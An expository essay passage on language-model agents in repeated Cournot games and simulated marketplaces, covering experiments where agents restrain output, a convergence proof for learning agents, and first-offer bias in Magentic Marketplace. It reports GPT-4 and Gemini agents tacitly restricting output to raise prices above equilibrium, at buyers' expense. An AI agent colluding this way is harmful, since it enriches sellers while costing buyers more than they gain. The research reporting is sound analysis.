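Either firm could earn more for one round by cheating. If its rival produces 3.75, a firm does best by producing 5.625, which earns it 31.6 and leaves the rival with 21.1. But if the rival then returns to an output of 5 for good, the cheating firm earns 25 per round instead of 28.1, and within two rounds it loses more than it gained by cheating. Restraint is therefore sensible for a firm that expects the game to last and its rival to notice and respond.

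Economists call this kind of model Cournot competition. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used the same numbers with agents based on Gemini Pro. Both agents began with an output of 5. One then cut its output to 4, earning 24 instead of 25 that round, and the other followed. By the fifth round both were producing 3.75. When the researchers made the second agent cheat by producing 5.625, the first raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 once the second had cut back. Near the end, when there was little future cooperation left to protect, the agents raised their output again, and one finished with the exact best response to an output of 4.5.

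This looks like conditional cooperation, but the prompt may explain much of it. In their example of a cooperative prompt, written for a related bidding game, Yao and colleagues told the agent to aim for cooperation, match an opponent who cooperates and punish one who doesn't. When they told agents to maximise only the current round's profit, play converged to equilibrium. Agents that could see only the total output of several rivals behaved erratically.

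*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) found restraint in output among agents based on GPT-4 that had not been told whom they were playing or how the market worked. The agents chose both how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering costs. GPT-4 reached equilibrium in all three runs against a firm that always played its equilibrium strategy, and in all three against a firm that best-responded to the previous period. In nine runs between two GPT-4 firms, however, output fell to as little as half the equilibrium level. Prices averaged from 110% to more than 180% of the equilibrium price, and profits were usually above the equilibrium level, though not always evenly shared.

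Deshpande and Jacobson argue that this was deliberate, since the same model could optimise against other opponents and kept its investment close to the best level. They also calculate that if both firms had switched to best responses at any point, output would have reached equilibrium in about three steps. That shows the firms could have reached equilibrium, but not that either agent held back output because it feared retaliation. Making one firm suddenly produce more, as Yao and colleagues did, tests this more directly. If the rival wouldn't react, a firm that holds back output is giving up profit.

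In markets with five firms of different sizes, the four larger firms restricted their output, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its equilibrium amount and earned more than twice its equilibrium profit. This makes sense because a small firm can sell more at the high price without lowering it much.

Strategies that are profitable for sellers can be bad for everyone else. Suppose the duopolists have no costs and the price is 15 minus total output. Restraint raises the price from 5 to 7.5 and cuts sales from 10 units to 7.5. Buyers' total gain, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, is half the square of total output, so it falls from 50 to 28.1. Buyers lose about 21.9, while the two firms together gain only 6.25. A regulator has good reason to object to agents that harm buyers in this way, but that is not an objection to the agents'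 rationality. Deshpande and Jacobson found that making the two largest of the five firms play best responses returned prices almost to the equilibrium level.

### What a convergence proof guarantees

Kang (2026) proves in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that agents end up close to equilibrium if they learn from their opponents' behaviour and respond well to what they learn. The game repeats indefinitely, and every agent sees all past actions. Each agent starts with beliefs about its opponents' strategies, meaning their rules for responding to any history of play, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule.

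An agent that weighed all its beliefs together would choose the best response to them as a whole. Kang doubts that language models do this. His agents instead pick one possible opponent strategy at random, according to its current probability, and play the best response to that one. The argument has three steps:

1. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the loss from this shortcut is at most the chance that two independent picks would differ. If an agent is 90% sure that its rival retaliates and 10% sure that it never does, the loss is at most 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is at most 0.02. As the agent learns which strategy it faces, the loss vanishes.
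2. If an agent never rules out anything that can really happen, its forecasts of future play become accurate along the path the game actually takes. Forecasts for situations that never arise can stay wrong.
3. When every agent's response is nearly optimal given its forecasts, and those forecasts are nearly right, no agent can gain much by changing its strategy. From some point on, play is therefore close to an approximate equilibrium of the rest of the game.

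The result depends on strong assumptions. For the version with random picks, each agent must consider a finite list of strategies that includes its opponent's true one, and the history must eventually rule out the alternatives that would call for a different response. The proof doesn't cover games like rock-paper-scissors, which have no equilibrium without randomising. It also puts no limit on how many rounds the agents need before the result holds, so we can infer little from it about a match of 50 rounds.

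Firms in a repeated duopoly can limit output instead of competing and still be in equilibrium. For example, each firm could make 3.75 units and return to 5 for good if the other cheats, provided both care enough about future profits. Kang shows that agents which forecast only the next move and respond to it approach an equilibrium of the single round, which in this duopoly is 5 units each. Agents that plan further ahead may keep output lower. He also cites research on real markets in which adopting pricing algorithms is associated with higher profit margins where few firms compete.

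Whether ordinary language model agents meet the conditions is an empirical question. Kang cites evidence that they update roughly as Bayesians in stable, repeated settings, and reports that simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B agree with the theory. But in the simulations testing his procedure, software gave the model a list of possible opponent strategies and worked out the best reply by simulating the candidates. Without this software, a model may do neither step well, as when Qwen2.5-7B kept relying on an agent that was usually wrong.

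### Taking the first offer

Agents in a marketplace may have to decide before they have learned anything about their rivals. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order. Customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues call this a severe bias.

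Taking the first offer is not always a mistake. In Bansal and colleagues' related test of whether agents favour businesses listed first, the three businesses were identical. If the offers in the test of response order were also identical, accepting the first one left the customer no worse off. The experiments in which businesses differed give stronger evidence of harm. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list brings in more unsuitable businesses, whose early offers agents then accept, though they did not isolate this cause.

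Competition can justify deciding quickly, as it did for the agents whose competitor might seize an urn. Suppose a meal is worth $20 to a customer, and three suitable offers will arrive in turn, with prices spread evenly at random between $8 and $12. The first costs $10 on average, for a gain of $10. The cheapest of the three costs $9 on average, for a gain of $11. If waiting leaves the customer with nothing with probability h, the average gain from waiting is $11(1 − h), which is more than $10 only if h is below about 9%. A customer's agent that has to choose before seeing any prices should therefore take the first offer if h is above that threshold.

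An agent that can see the first price should be more selective. If the price is $12, accepting gains only $8, while waiting for the other two offers gains an average of $10.67 unless they disappear. The agent should accept the first offer regardless of price only if the risk of the others disappearing exceeds 25%.

In Magentic Marketplace, a customer's gain is the value of a suitable order minus its price, with nothing subtracted for waiting. If offers neither expire nor run out, speed has no value, and an agent that passes up a cheaper offer has made a mistake. Accepting an offer without checking that it is suitable is worse, because an order that lacks one required item or amenity is worth nothing and the customer still pays for it. The agents may have picked up a habit of accepting quickly, which suits markets where good offers vanish. Researchers could test this by making offers expire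 in some runs and truthfully telling the agents in others that they won't. An agent that was responding to rivalry would wait when told that offers won't expire.

Businesses benefit from replying quickly as long as customers' agents rarely look at a second offer. A restaurant that spends an extra minute preparing a better offer may lose the order to one that replied at once. A benchmark that ignored the other restaurants would rate the quick reply as careless, even though it is the best response to these buyers.
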